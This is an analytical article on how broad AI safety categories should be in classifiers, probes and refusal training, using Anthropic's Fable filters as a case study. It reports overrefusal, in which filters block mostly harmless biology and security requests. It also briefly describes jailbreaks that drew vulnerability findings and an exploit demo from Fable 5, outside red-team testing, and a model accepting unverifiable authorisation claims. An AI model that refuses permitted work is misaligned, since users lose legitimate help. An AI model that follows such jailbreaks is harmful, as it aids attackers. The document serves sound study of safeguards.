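# How broad or narrow to make safety categories in AI classifiers, activation monitors and refusal training

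## What it means for a safety category to be broad or narrow

A safety category is a named class of requests or outputs that an AI system should treat in a particular way, usually by blocking them, declining them or passing them to a human reviewer. Examples include "fraud" and "biological weapons". Companies that offer large language models rely on these categories because some of the requests their models receive are ones nobody should help with. A system's full set of categories is its taxonomy. Most taxonomies divide parent categories into subcategories.

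Anyone writing a safety taxonomy has to choose how broad each category is. A category might cover all of biology, only research on pathogens, or a single laboratory technique. The choice is hard because much knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, so a category defined by subject rarely separates all the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

### Where categories do their work

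Safety categories matter in classifiers, activation monitors and refusal training, and one example can illustrate all three. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) uses two requests about a filing cabinet. One asks how to break into a locked cabinet and steal sensitive documents. The other asks how to get into a cabinet and take out documents legally and securely. Two requests like these, which share topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, form a matched pair. Suppose an operator has a category called "property crime and theft" and wants to stop the first request and answer the second.

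A text classifier is a separate model that takes the text of a request or an answer and labels it harmful or harmless, often with a category. It would label the burglar's request "unsafe, property crime" and the office worker's "safe".

An activation monitor, also called a probe, does the same job using a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while it processes text. The probe is a small detector that turns those numbers into a score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that probes are attractive because the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. The main model would process both cabinet requests, and the probe should give the first a high score and the second a low one.

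In refusal training, developers train the model itself rather than a separate detector. They use harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, until the model declines the first cabinet request on its own. In classifiers, activation monitors and refusal training alike, the category comes from the training examples. Someone labels the burglar's request harmful and the office worker's harmless, and training fits whatever pattern separates the two groups.

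### Scope, subdivision, threshold and output label

People may mean any of four things when they call a filter "broad", and an operator can change each one independently.

Scope is how much a category covers. "Property crime and theft" has a wide scope, while "breaking into locked office furniture" has a narrow one that excludes shoplifting. Subdivision is how many smaller categories that scope is split into. An operator could divide property crime into burglary, shoplifting, document theft and fifty others and still cover the same requests. The width of a scope therefore doesn't determine how finely it is subdivided.

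The threshold is the score above which a detector flags an item. Kramár and colleagues first train the probe to produce a score, then choose a threshold, τ, and the system acts only on requests that score above it. Lowering τ makes the filter flag more requests without changing the category's definition. Refusal training usually has no such threshold, since the model's readiness to refuse depends on the mix of its training examples, but Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added one in *Refusal Tokens*. They trained a model to begin each response with a marker meaning either "refuse" or "respond". The probability of the "refuse" marker serves as the score, and the operator can raise or lower the threshold without retraining. In another version, they used five refusal markers, one for each category of request, so that the operator could adjust each category separately.

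A safety margin is the set of requests that an operator blocks out of caution despite judging them very likely harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one around the biology filter of its model Claude Fable 5. A wide scope, a low threshold or both can produce such a margin, and a user whose request is blocked cannot tell which of these caused it.

The output label, which the system reports at run time, can be much coarser than the categories used to build the system. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly released text classifier whose developers wrote 46 policies, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary harmless ones, and divided them into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. They used the subcategories to decide which training examples to generate and which harmless examples to include alongside the harmful ones. The classifier learned to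 produce only 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a policy area, and these are reduced to "safe" or "unsafe" for the final decision.

A second way to train on fine categories but output coarse ones is to teach the model the fine labels and add up its answers. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers, calculating the probability of a coarse class as the sum of the probabilities of the fine classes inside it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a classifier gives the burglar's request 0.40 for burglary, 0.35 for document theft and 0.10 for lock-picking. The total for property crime is 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, the parent category flags the request, but none of the three subcategories would flag it alone. Subdividing a category can therefore change what a filter catches, depending on whether the operator applies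 the threshold to each subcategory or to their total. Jain and colleagues tried both rules for their refusal markers, comparing the threshold with either the highest category score or the sum of the scores.

### Counting the errors

A filter can go wrong in two directions. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Precision answers a different question: of everything the filter flagged, what share was really harmful? With TP for harmful items flagged, FN for harmful items missed, FP for harmless items flagged and TN for harmless items let through:

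- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- false negative rate = FN / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Overrefusal means blocking or declining a request that the system should have answered, whether the cause is a filter or the model's own training.

These definitions can mislead anyone comparing categories of different scope. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside its scope. By that standard, a filter whose scope is "all of biology" makes no mistake when it blocks a pupil's homework question, even though blocking it is overrefusal. An operator could even lower the measured false positive rate by widening the category's definition without changing the classifier. A fair comparison needs a single judgement of which requests are harmful, made independently of either category.

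The following invented example uses such a judgement. A service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. One filter uses a broad category and another uses a narrow one.

| | Broad category | Narrow category |
|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful requests caught | 950 | 700 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 300 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 49,050 | 1,300 |
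| False negative rate | 5% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 4.9% | 0.13% |
| Precision | 1.9% | 35% |

Of every 100 requests that the broad filter blocks, 98 are harmless, even though its false positive rate is only 4.9%. There are 999 harmless requests for each harmful one, so even a small false positive rate produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a filter that flags nothing would be right 99.9% of the time and would score higher than both of these filters.

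Real detectors show the same pattern. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When attacks make up 0.1% of cases, as in the invented example, this detector's precision is 0.004, or about 249 false alarms for each true one. Precision also varied with the kind of harmless traffic, and at a 2% attack rate it was 0.117 against ordinary harmless cases and 0.039 against deliberately difficult ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts only 0.1% of harmless interactions. With attacks again at 0.1%, its precision is 47.4%. For half the alerts to be right, false alarms have to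 be roughly as rare as attacks.

Whether the broad filter is better than the narrow one depends on how much harm a missed request could do. Moving from narrow to broad catches 250 more harmful requests and blocks 47,750 more harmless ones, or 191 for each extra catch. That is far too many for advice on stealing from filing cabinets, but it may be justified for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. As a general rule, Google's machine learning course recommends favouring a low miss rate when misses are worse than false alarms.

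The table also can't show that scope caused the difference, because the same category with two different thresholds could produce two columns much like these. Attributing the difference to scope would require comparing the filters at the same false positive rate, or the same false negative rate, and checking whether a gap remains.

### Two claims about breadth

The invented figures reflect two common beliefs, that broad categories cause overrefusal and that narrow categories miss harmful requests once somebody rewords them. Each belief comes with a proposed mechanism, which is easier to examine than the belief itself.

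One argument against broad labels is that they teach a classifier to recognize the topic instead of the harm. If every training example about locks and cabinets is a burglar's request, and the harmless examples are about recipes and holiday plans, the classifier can separate the two groups by the word "cabinet" alone. Training then doesn't push it to learn more, so it blocks an office worker who asks about a locked cabinet.

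Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this on activation monitors. Probes for five models were trained on general collections of harmful and harmless requests, where they reached an AUROC of at least 0.996, and then run unchanged on 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. They caught 66 to 70 of the harmful requests but also blocked 48 to 69 of the harmless ones. This is strong evidence that a detector can learn the topic and still score very well until it is tested on harmless requests about that topic. It is weaker evidence against broad categories themselves, because when Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs for three of the models, AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The original probes seem to have blocked so many harmless requests because their training data lacked harmless examples close to the harmful ones, and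 the training data for a broad category can include those.

Refusal training shows a similar effect. Xue and colleagues took harmful training requests, removed the harmful part and kept the rest. They produced the office worker's request this way. Before training, one model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. It refused all of them after training on harmful requests alone, and 71% after training that gave most of the weight to harmless examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that stock refusal sentences that appear in training only alongside a particular keyword also affect how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

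Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) start from the same complaint in *GAVEL*, their paper on a rule-based activation monitor. They note that a detector trained on hate speech will flag harmless talk about ethnic cultures. But some overrefusal has little to do with categories. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes for chemical and biological weapons flagged harmless expert discussion even after training with plenty of harmless material from the field. They traced this partly to how the probes combine evidence, which lets a few alarming words determine the score. Requiring several stretches of text to support the verdict reduced the false flags without changing any category.

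A narrow category, such as "breaking into locked office furniture", may have only a few hundred training examples, many of them phrased alike. A system trained on them can learn to identify them by their phrasing alone, and it then misses a burglar's request that is worded differently.

Detectors do learn phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on requests from the collections they had trained on, but recognised between 0 and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections. When the researchers replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the sentence pattern, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, the probes mostly still flagged it. Rewording the innocent versions removed most of the false alarms. Relying on phrasing therefore causes both missed harm and overrefusal,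 and these probes did so even though they were trained on broad collections of harmful requests.

Text classifiers are also sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased model answers without changing their meaning and ran them through six open classifiers. Among answers that a classifier had confidently marked unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that flipped the verdict. Most open classifiers of this kind use about 9 to 14 categories, by *HaloGuard 1.0*'s count, so sensitivity to wording is not confined to narrow labels. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Pinneri and Louizos varied the width of a category, so their results don't show whether narrow labels make it worse. Refusals can also depend on wording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) documents models that accept one phrasing of a harmless request and reject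 a close paraphrase.

The second claim is also ambiguous, because it could be about how much of a subject the categories cover or how finely they divide it. A single narrow category leaves most of property crime uncovered, so a reworded request can easily fall outside it. But some theory suggests that fifty narrow categories that together cover the whole subject could do better than one broad label. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) proves, for image data with a suitable hierarchy, that coarse labels teach a network only the common, easy features, while fine labels also teach rarer ones, which help on hard cases where the common features are weak or absent. A reworded request that avoids the usual vocabulary looks like such a case, though applying the result to language is a guess. The benefit also has a limit, since training on extremely fine labels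 does harm, according to *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024).

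## Deciding what a category should cover

Someone has to write down what a category covers before anyone collects training examples. The right scope depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, what share of requests on the subject is legitimate, whether a request's wording reveals its purpose, how much the model adds to what people can already find, and what happens to users when the filter blocks their requests. Anthropic changed the scope of the filters on its Claude Fable models several times in 2026 and explained most of the changes, which makes them a useful example of how these considerations conflict.

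### What the scope depends on

A developer can justify more wrong blocks for each harmful request stopped when the worst case is more severe, and that severity depends on the model as well as the subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 distinguishes a model that could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon from one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Fable 5.1 at the lower of these levels, with some uncertainty. A category that is wide enough for one model may be too narrow for a more capable one, even if the subject is the same.

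A wide category hurts more people when a larger share of the requests it covers are legitimate. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for working ransomware, so a developer can block the whole subject and affect few legitimate users. Setting a category is much harder in biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why it struggles to tell beneficial uses of biology from harmful ones.

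That share has to be measured inside the category, because an average over the whole service doesn't show it. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that all its new safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If most sessions are about ordinary coding and writing, a filter could stop a working virologist almost every time and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

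Some harmful requests are obvious from their wording, but others read exactly like legitimate ones. A penetration tester, paid by a company to break into its network, asks the same questions as a criminal. Anthropic says in its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. Dividing "breaking into networks" into twenty narrower categories doesn't help here, because each would still include requests from both testers and criminals.

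Developers use the term "uplift" for how much a model adds to what somebody could do without it. Uplift is awkward to build into a category because someone has to keep narrowing the category as public tools improve. Anthropic's account includes an example of this in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The example is Log4Shell, a famous software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then, when no other tool could, would have been graded as a serious problem. Today it would score zero because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, even though the model would be doing the same thing.

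The last consideration is what the system does after it flags a request. Refusal is the harshest response, but with Fable models, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains how this works. In the Claude apps, the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The filter may then flag the same earlier message again. It also reads files, web results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger it. Customers who connect their own software to Claude get no fallback unless they configure one.

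Falling back to a weaker model matters little to someone who wants a symptom explained, since the weaker model can do that well, but it matters a lot to someone who chose Fable for the abilities that the filter withholds. Users also care whether they can tell that a filter has affected their answer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts how Anthropic first planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to a narrow set of requests about building frontier AI models without telling the user, then reversed the decision within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction. Although the category was small, the affected users would not have known to rephrase their requests or use another tool.

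A developer can also let the answer through and review the conversation afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that asks Claude after each response whether the conversation looked harmful. At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't count harm that both overlooked. Review doesn't interrupt users, so it can cover a much wider category than blocking could. Because it happens after the model has answered, it may be good enough for a fraud that takes weeks to carry out, but it is a poor defence against someone who needed a single answer about a pathogen.

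### Biology: almost everything blocked, then less

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's filters blocked only a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons. In the Fable 5 launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because its models had become much better at real scientific tasks and it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research.

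As evidence for the second reason, it described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They beat specialised protein models, even though Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them to do this. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

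This is a good argument against the old, narrow category. A question about the shell of a therapeutic virus mentions no weapon, so a filter for questions about weapons would let it through. But the argument doesn't justify blocking questions about blood tests, and Anthropic never claimed that it did. The filter covered blood tests because the company could only have a very broad classifier ready in time. Anthropic later explained that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. So Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked and sent to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

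The breadth of the category at launch thus reflected the state of the classifier as much as the danger of the subject. That seems defensible for a short period if somebody keeps refining the boundary. It would be harder to defend permanently, since nearly everyone the category stops is harmless.

The interventions frustrated users, as Anthropic had expected. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes them as a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

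Anthropic tested Fable 5 without its production filters on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the model refused 0.01% of them. If those requests resemble what people really ask, almost all the overrefusal that users met on such subjects must have come from the filters rather than the model's training.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a replacement. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to stop and what to allow. The new rules described harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on them. Anthropic then retrained the classifier on new data generated from these rules. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask about lab results and symptoms or get help with a biology course, and doctors and nurses could get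 more help with clinical work.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic lists drug design as well, and advises professional biologists not to use Fable models for research.

Anthropic reduced the safety margin in August but kept the category it meant to block very broad. Both versions were meant to stop clearly harmful requests and dual-use research, and Anthropic still treats whole fields such as virology as dual use. Most of the wrong blocks went away when somebody wrote down what the harmless cases were and trained the classifier on them, which suggests that broad categories are not the only cause of overrefusal.

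Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no figure for harmful requests that the old filter would have stopped and the new one misses. The system card for Fable 5.1 has a section on how much harmful cybersecurity activity the filter catches, but no equivalent for biology.

The 85% drop in blocked requests doesn't show whether the filter still catches the harmful ones it exists to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old filter stopped 100,000 biology requests, 50 of them harmful, and the changed filter stops 15,000. Those 15,000 could include all 50 harmful requests or only 20 of them.

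A category's false positive rate depends on what the category is meant to cover. Anthropic says that biology was among the categories with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, and it therefore bills customers for some requests that the biology filter blocks. But the filter is meant to cover drug design, so a chemist working on a new medicine could have most of a day's requests blocked without Anthropic counting any of them as false positives.

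### Cybersecurity: four tiers and a safety margin

Anthropic never tried to block all of cybersecurity. People who defend computer systems need to do many of the things attackers do, and they are a large group of customers. In an account published after Fable 5's redeployment in July 2026, Anthropic divides cybersecurity into four tiers.

| Tier | What puts a task there | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
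|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Helps attackers far more than defenders, or could do extreme harm | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Could do great harm, but professionals do it every day | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a system | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
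| Low-risk dual use | Leans towards defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The tiers sort activities by who benefits from them, which is more useful than sorting by topic. In the table, improving or debugging malware is prohibited, while taking it apart to see how it works is benign. A filter that only recognised malware as a topic would get one of these wrong. The sorting is imperfect because defenders regularly use some techniques from the prohibited tier, such as ways of avoiding antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because real attackers use them so often.

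The tiers also account for uplift, rating the discovery of a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models would miss it and low-risk if they would catch it. This is sensible as policy but very hard for a classifier to apply, because someone who asks a model to check a program for flaws doesn't yet know which kind it contains, and the classifier can't yet determine this either.

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by adding a safety margin, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get past the filter. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin catches harmful requests that look slightly more innocent than they are. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that someone who gets a little way past the filter reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway.

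Security professionals disliked it immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force team, complained on X, in a post that SC Media quoted, that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related". Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, found that asking the model to write secure code triggered the safeguards. An article on longform.social about one expert's early tests suggested that the classifiers might be detecting cybersecurity as a subject without separating good uses from bad ones. A few people's experiences can't show whether this is true, because a large safety margin would produce the same complaints, and Anthropic said it had set one.

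Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 12 June, three days after launch. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic judged that the technique had elicited only responses that fell within the safety margin.

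Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, now flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the technique added little, the extra blocks prevented very little harm. But they addressed the government's concern, which a company may have to do regardless of its own estimates.

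The episode also suggests that a narrow target doesn't always keep side effects small. The new classifier targeted one technique, but Anthropic described that technique's output as routine defensive work, so a classifier that learned to block it was likely to block other routine work too.

Fable 5.1 brought new cybersecurity safeguards in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that they produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Some of the drop therefore comes from allowing what the filter used to block and some from a classifier that makes fewer mistakes, but Anthropic doesn't say how much comes from each. It also gives 60% as the average drop in interventions per session among users of Claude Code, its programming tool, which is a different quantity because interventions include correct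 blocks.

The new permission lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled binaries. According to the system card, searching binaries is more often an attacker's technique, because attackers tend not to have the source code.

This is a clever boundary because the classifier can detect whether a user has supplied source code, which is loosely related to whether they have permission to test the program. It can't detect permission directly. The relation is loose because anyone can download the source of an open-source program, including people who mean to attack it, and Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for examining binaries. Still, a distinction that is visible in the request and roughly follows intent is more useful than a precise one that the classifier would have to guess at.

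Fable 5.1 also applies a broad category first and a narrower one second. An activation monitor screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second model, trained on examples of harmful exchanges, then checks only that traffic, and the two models' outputs together determine whether to block it. Harmless requests that fall into the broad category are not blocked at the first stage, only sent to the second model.

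For cybersecurity, unlike biology, Anthropic published tests of both kinds of error. The classifiers caught nearly all of a set of harmful examples, so that test can no longer show improvement. On real traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5, though more than the less capable Opus 5. The examples are Anthropic's own and the grader is an AI model, so the results mainly measure how well the filter follows Anthropic's rules, not whether those rules are in the right place. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours testing the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic judged that the partial jailbreaks the firm reported relied on material that the policy allows. The classifier was already following the rules, so stopping those jailbreaks would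 require a wider category.

### When the answer depends on who is asking

Better definitions wouldn't help with most of the high-risk tier, because security testers and attackers both write exploits and can ask for them in exactly the same words. Users could say they have permission, but anyone can type that. The system card describes it as a flaw that the model behind Fable 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify.

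The alternative is to vet users before the conversation starts. Anthropic has two programmes for this, one for security work and one for the life sciences, which give approved users a version of the model with looser filters in their own field.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how the first works. Since October 2026, the program has had three levels: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Applicants describe their security work, prove their organisation's identity and confirm that it has certain security controls. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level. For the highest, Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth together with the US government. It also considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

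Approved organisations must still follow the normal usage policy, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access. By default, Anthropic also keeps the data it needs to look for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. The permission covers an organisation's own code and systems, and using it on behalf of customers requires a separate application. These conditions are an attempt to define "authorised", which no category of text could do.

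The life sciences programme is newer, and Anthropic said in September that it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. They use Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1) with filters designed for professional research, while the safeguards in other areas stay in place. At that time, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

This division was settled by the time Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, and it directs organisations that need more to the two programmes, which the company had recently expanded. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that only vetted organisations can use the less restricted model. The public version still falls back when asked about offensive security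 techniques or a large fraction of dual-use biology. It also falls back on a much narrower category, a short list of tasks in frontier AI development such as designing specialised chips, so the same product now has both broad and narrow categories.

Verification makes a broad public category easier to justify, because blocking virology for everyone else does much less harm if professional virologists can still get access. The remaining harm falls on people who can't get verified, such as a student, a hobbyist or a researcher at a small institute abroad, and a filter's error rates don't show how they are affected. Verification also only checks identity, and a verified employee can still have bad intentions, which is presumably why Anthropic wants to keep the data.

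### Political content: from a subject to a kind of conduct

Anthropic had earlier narrowed a category in a subject where one bad answer does far less damage. For years its usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with Claude, prohibited all lobbying and campaign content. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company thought the ban appropriate while nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes. Users then reported that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, the policy prohibited only uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involve targeting voters and campaigns.

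The considerations that kept virology blocked favor a narrower rule for political writing. Most political writing is legitimate, people can write a campaign leaflet without a model, and a single misleading leaflet does limited harm. The danger comes mainly from large-scale deception, so it makes sense for the rule to prohibit deception rather than political content in general. Anthropic published no measurements of how the change affected either kind of error, and a rule for customers doesn't show how any classifier behaved.

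Deception can be as hard to see in a request as authorisation. A message supporting a candidate reads the same whether a real volunteer or a fake account posts it. But some of the work that deception requires looks different from legitimate campaigning. In the system card's tests of influence operations, the model helped with the ordinary messaging for a social media campaign but declined to write the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

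## When to split a category and when to merge

After setting a category's scope, an operator has to decide how finely to divide it. Published taxonomies range from about a dozen categories to HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories, and neither extreme is inherently right. Splitting a category is useful when the system will treat the parts differently, or when the same detector score means different things in different parts. Otherwise, splitting mostly adds labelling work and false alarms.

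### How published taxonomies divide harm

Meta's Llama Guard classifiers use a flat list of about a dozen hazards, which Meta based on a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The classifier gives a verdict and, if it is "unsafe", lists the hazards involved. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives "unsafe, S1: Violent Crimes" as an example from the version that reads images.

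*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a classifier from Alibaba that takes its categories from S-Eval, a safety benchmark with 28 categories in 9 broad dimensions. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one from Ant Group with 8 dimensions (one of them for benign content), 27 categories and more than 80 specific risk types. Both built-in lists are defaults, and operators can add or rewrite categories in plain language while the classifier is running.

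*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, labels the unsafe runs of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools. Each unsafe run gets one label from each of three lists, which cover where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. The lists have 32 labels in total, which can describe 1,120 combinations.

*Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes TACOS, a taxonomy for medical chatbots. Its 21 classes include harmless queries as well as harmful ones, because the chatbot uses the class to decide what to do next.

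| Taxonomy | Size | What it mainly divides on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | About a dozen hazards | Kinds of crime and kinds of content |
| S-Eval, in *YuFeng-XGuard* | 9 dimensions, 28 categories | A mixture of topic, act and victim |
| *SingGuard* | 8 dimensions, 27 categories, over 80 risk types | Mostly topic, with a branch for agents and one for harmless content |
| *AgentDoG* | 8 sources, 14 failures, 10 harms | Cause, behaviour and consequence, each on its own list |
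| TACOS | 21 classes | What the chatbot should do with the query |

The mixture in S-Eval makes its categories overlap. A request for help breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents fits "property infringement" because it is theft, "physical security" because that category covers lock-picking, and "commercial secret" if the documents belong to a business, so two careful annotators could choose different labels and both be right.

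*AgentDoG* criticises earlier agent taxonomies for the same fault. They put prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, in the same list as unauthorised access. Prompt injection is a cause and unauthorised access is its consequence, so one incident can fit both categories. Listing causes and consequences separately removes that conflict, but some labels are still not obvious. For example, the paper itself describes unauthorised access as a consequence in one place and as a behaviour in another.

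Overlap between categories does little harm in a filter that blocks them all in the same way, but it matters when the operator sets a different threshold for each category or counts incidents by category to see which problems are growing.

### Topic, act and intent

A category defined by topic, such as chemical weapons, is the easiest to label and detect because its vocabulary is usually distinctive. The typical error, as the tests on matched pairs showed, is flagging harmless requests about the same topic. Splitting the topic into smaller ones doesn't fix this, because people ask harmless questions about almost any smaller topic too.

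A category can instead cover an act the user wants the model to perform, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers. Errors then come from acts with both good and bad uses, such as writing exploits, and from forms of harmful help that nobody listed.

Intent is closest to what operators care about, but a filter sees only text, and people can hide or invent their reasons. Annotators also have to guess at intent. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had annotators describe the intent behind each prompt and rate its harm on a four-point scale. After the ratings were reduced to safe or harmful, the annotators' agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The prompts were unusually hard, because the study selected ones that a strong classifier got wrong. Even so, 27.5% of them received a different safe-or-harmful label from their label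 in the original dataset, which is a lot of noise for a classifier to learn from.

An operator also has to choose whether a category describes prompts or whole exchanges. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that labels on prompts matched labels on the resulting exchanges only 57% to 63% of the time. Most mismatches were malicious prompts that received safe responses. Of 6,000 prompts, 53% were labeled malicious, but only 509 got a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, and 18 got one from all seven. An operator with a single "unsafe" category for both malicious prompts and harmful responses should therefore usually split it before dividing anything by subject.

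### When a split changes a decision

Suppose a detector gives each request a calibrated probability p of being harmful, so that, for example, one in five requests scored 0.20 is harmful. Let c_FP be the loss from blocking a harmless request and c_FN the loss from letting a harmful one through, with zero loss for correct decisions.

- The expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × c_FP.
- The expected cost of allowing is p × c_FN.

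Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN. Rearranging gives the rule:

**block when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)**

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrong block, so nobody has to measure how bad either error is on its own. The threshold is 0.1 if a miss is 9 times as bad as a wrong block, and 0.001 if it is 999 times as bad. The broad filter in the earlier invented example blocked 191 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it caught, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than 191 times as bad as a wrong block.

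Now suppose the operator splits the category. If the costs are the same in every subcategory and the scores are calibrated in each of them, every subcategory gets the same threshold. Learning that a request is about burglary and not shoplifting changes neither its probability nor the threshold, so the system makes exactly the decisions it made before. To change anything, the subcategories have to differ in their costs, in their calibration or in how the system should respond. (Training on finer labels might also produce better scores, but that is a reason to split the training data, not the thresholds.)

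#### Different costs

Here is an invented case. A category called "dangerous chemicals" receives 10,000 requests, and the detector gives each of them one of two scores.

| Subcategory and score | Requests | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals, 0.01 | 8,000 | 80 |
| Household chemicals, 0.20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Chemical weapons, 0.01 | 900 | 9 |
| Chemical weapons, 0.20 | 100 | 20 |

A wrong block counts as 1 unit of harm in both subcategories. A missed harmful request counts as 9 units if it is about household chemicals and 999 if it is about chemical weapons, so the thresholds for blocking are a 0.1 probability of harm for household chemicals and 0.001 for chemical weapons.

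| Policy | Household cost | Weapons cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
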